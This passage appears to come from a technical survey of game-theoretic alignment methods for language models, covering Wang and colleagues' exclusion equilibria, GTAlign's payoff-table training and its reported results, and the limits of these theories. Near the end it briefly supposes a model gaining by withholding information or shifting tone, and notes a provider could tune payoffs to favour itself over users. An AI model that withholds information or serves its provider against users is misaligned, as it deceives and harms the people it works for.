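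An equilibrium in which some weights are zero doesn't always exclude a group, although Wang and colleagues consider exclusion inevitable in such equilibria and therefore focus on those with positive weights. They define political exclusion as every model ignoring a group, and models can specialise in different groups. Suppose two models face groups with 60% and 40% of the population, and β_A = β_D = 1. With only two groups, the inconsistency penalty is the same for every choice of weights, so we can ignore it. In the equilibrium given by the formula, both models choose (0.6, 0.4) and get a utility of 0. In another equilibrium, one model serves only the larger group and the other only the smaller. Their utilities are then 0.6 and 0.4, and neither group is excluded.

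The experiments measured how the fine-tuned group models differ, and the formula used those measurements as inputs. No models played the game, and population share was used as a proxy for the attention an account would attract. The results are predictions from an assumed utility function, and there is no evidence yet that competing models behave this way.

### Combining the user's payoff with the model's

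GTAlign, developed by Zhu and colleagues, treats a conversation as a game between a user and a model. The user can ask a vague or a detailed question. The model can answer directly, ask for clarification, or answer and add a question that continues the conversation. Before responding, the model writes out the payoffs for all six combinations. It then looks for the combination with the highest joint welfare, not for an equilibrium, and chooses its style of response accordingly.

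Zhu and colleagues compare the default conversation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which a vague question and a direct answer give each side a payoff of 1, although both could get 3. The comparison isn't exact, because a vague question isn't always the user's best choice. If the model asks for clarification, the user does better by giving details.

For training, Zhu and colleagues score each response with two payoffs. The user's payoff U gives answer quality a weight of 0.5, suitable length 0.2 and short reasoning 0.3. The model's payoff L gives quality 0.4 and length 0.2, and the remaining 0.4 rewards the model for following GTAlign's format and handling the payoff table correctly. The training reward is the geometric mean of the two:

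$$W = \sqrt{U L}$$

This is the Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights, so it favours balanced payoffs. Zhu and colleagues chose it because it treats the two sides alike, increases with each payoff, and is zero if either payoff is zero.

Zhu and colleagues combine the objectives linearly within each payoff, then combine the payoffs nonlinearly into one number. They calculate W for each response, and reinforcement learning then maximises the average W, so the criterion is ESR. Applying the geometric mean directly to the rewards of the three responses in the earlier example, with the same KL penalty, would raise the balanced response's probability to 96%.

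The user does not learn during training, so this is ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning. Calling L "LLM welfare" is also misleading, because L measures things the designer wants from the model.

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on four kinds of question. They compared W with U alone, L alone, and an equal-weight sum of the two. The table gives the average answer score and user payoff.

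| Task | Answer score: GTAlign | Answer score: equal-weight sum | User payoff: GTAlign | User payoff: trained on U alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.498 | 0.419 | 0.417 | 0.378 |
| Writing | 0.762 | 0.725 | 0.465 | 0.472 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.923 | 0.910 | 0.656 | 0.735 |
| Safety | 0.980 | 0.609 | 0.622 | 0.751 |

On all four tasks, GTAlign gave better answers than the model trained on the sum. This is better evidence than its 7.2% advantage in W, because it was trained on W. On three of the tasks, however, training on U alone gave users a higher payoff. Human raters gave GTAlign an average of 4.15 out of 5 and supervised fine-tuning 3.73, but they did not rate the model trained on the sum, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the geometric mean helped.

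Zhu and colleagues also changed the weights inside U and L by 0.1 and concluded that the results were stable. Their measure was Pareto coverage, a score based on how the responses compare with the best trade-offs found, and it ranged from 52.1% to 59.0%. But two sets of weights each appear twice in their results for U, with scores that differ by 2.1 percentage points for one set and 2.9 for the other, so much of the apparent effect of the weights could be chance.

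A provider can also steer the trained model by editing the payoff table while it responds. If users pay by the token, the provider can subtract this cost from the users' payoffs. In one example, the model then answers directly instead of asking for clarification. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could use the same technique to favour itself over the user.

### How far the theory carries over

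The reduction under ESR is the result that applies most directly to language models. If a user cares about each response or conversation, a designer can apply a nonlinear utility function to the total rewards for that response or conversation and train the model on the result, as GTAlign does for single responses. This works for a language model of any size, because the designer never has to write down a payoff table. If several models learn together, the reduction still gives each a single reward, but it doesn't make an equilibrium easy to find.

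These papers provide much less for SER. *LLM Active Alignment* has an exact SER version, but only because a few weights describe each model's behaviour. None of the three papers involves training several language models with nonlinear utility functions over average payoffs, the setting in which an equilibrium may not exist.

The theory also assumes that the designer knows every player's utility function. CAGE relies on reward models, and other reward models score its results, so an error they share would go unnoticed. Wang and colleagues assumed their utility function, and Zhu and colleagues set the weights in theirs by hand. If the utility functions are wrong, the resulting equilibrium may not be stable for the people whom the models serve.

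Language models also violate the assumption that action sets are small. With 50 candidates for each token, there are about 10⁸⁷⁰ possible 512-token responses. To avoid this many options, CAGE plays a separate game for each token, Wang and colleagues let models choose only among groups, and GTAlign reduces a conversation to six combinations. But as with the restricted price game, an equilibrium of the small game may not be stable in the full one. In the full game, a model might gain by changing its tone, withholding information or mixing groups differently from one topic to the next.

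Exact best responses are realistic only in these small games. A CAGE principal can compute one by searching for a single number, $u_j$. Training a whole language model finds only an approximate best response. None of the three papers retrains one language model while holding the others fixed, so they don't show whether a group of trained language models would be stable.
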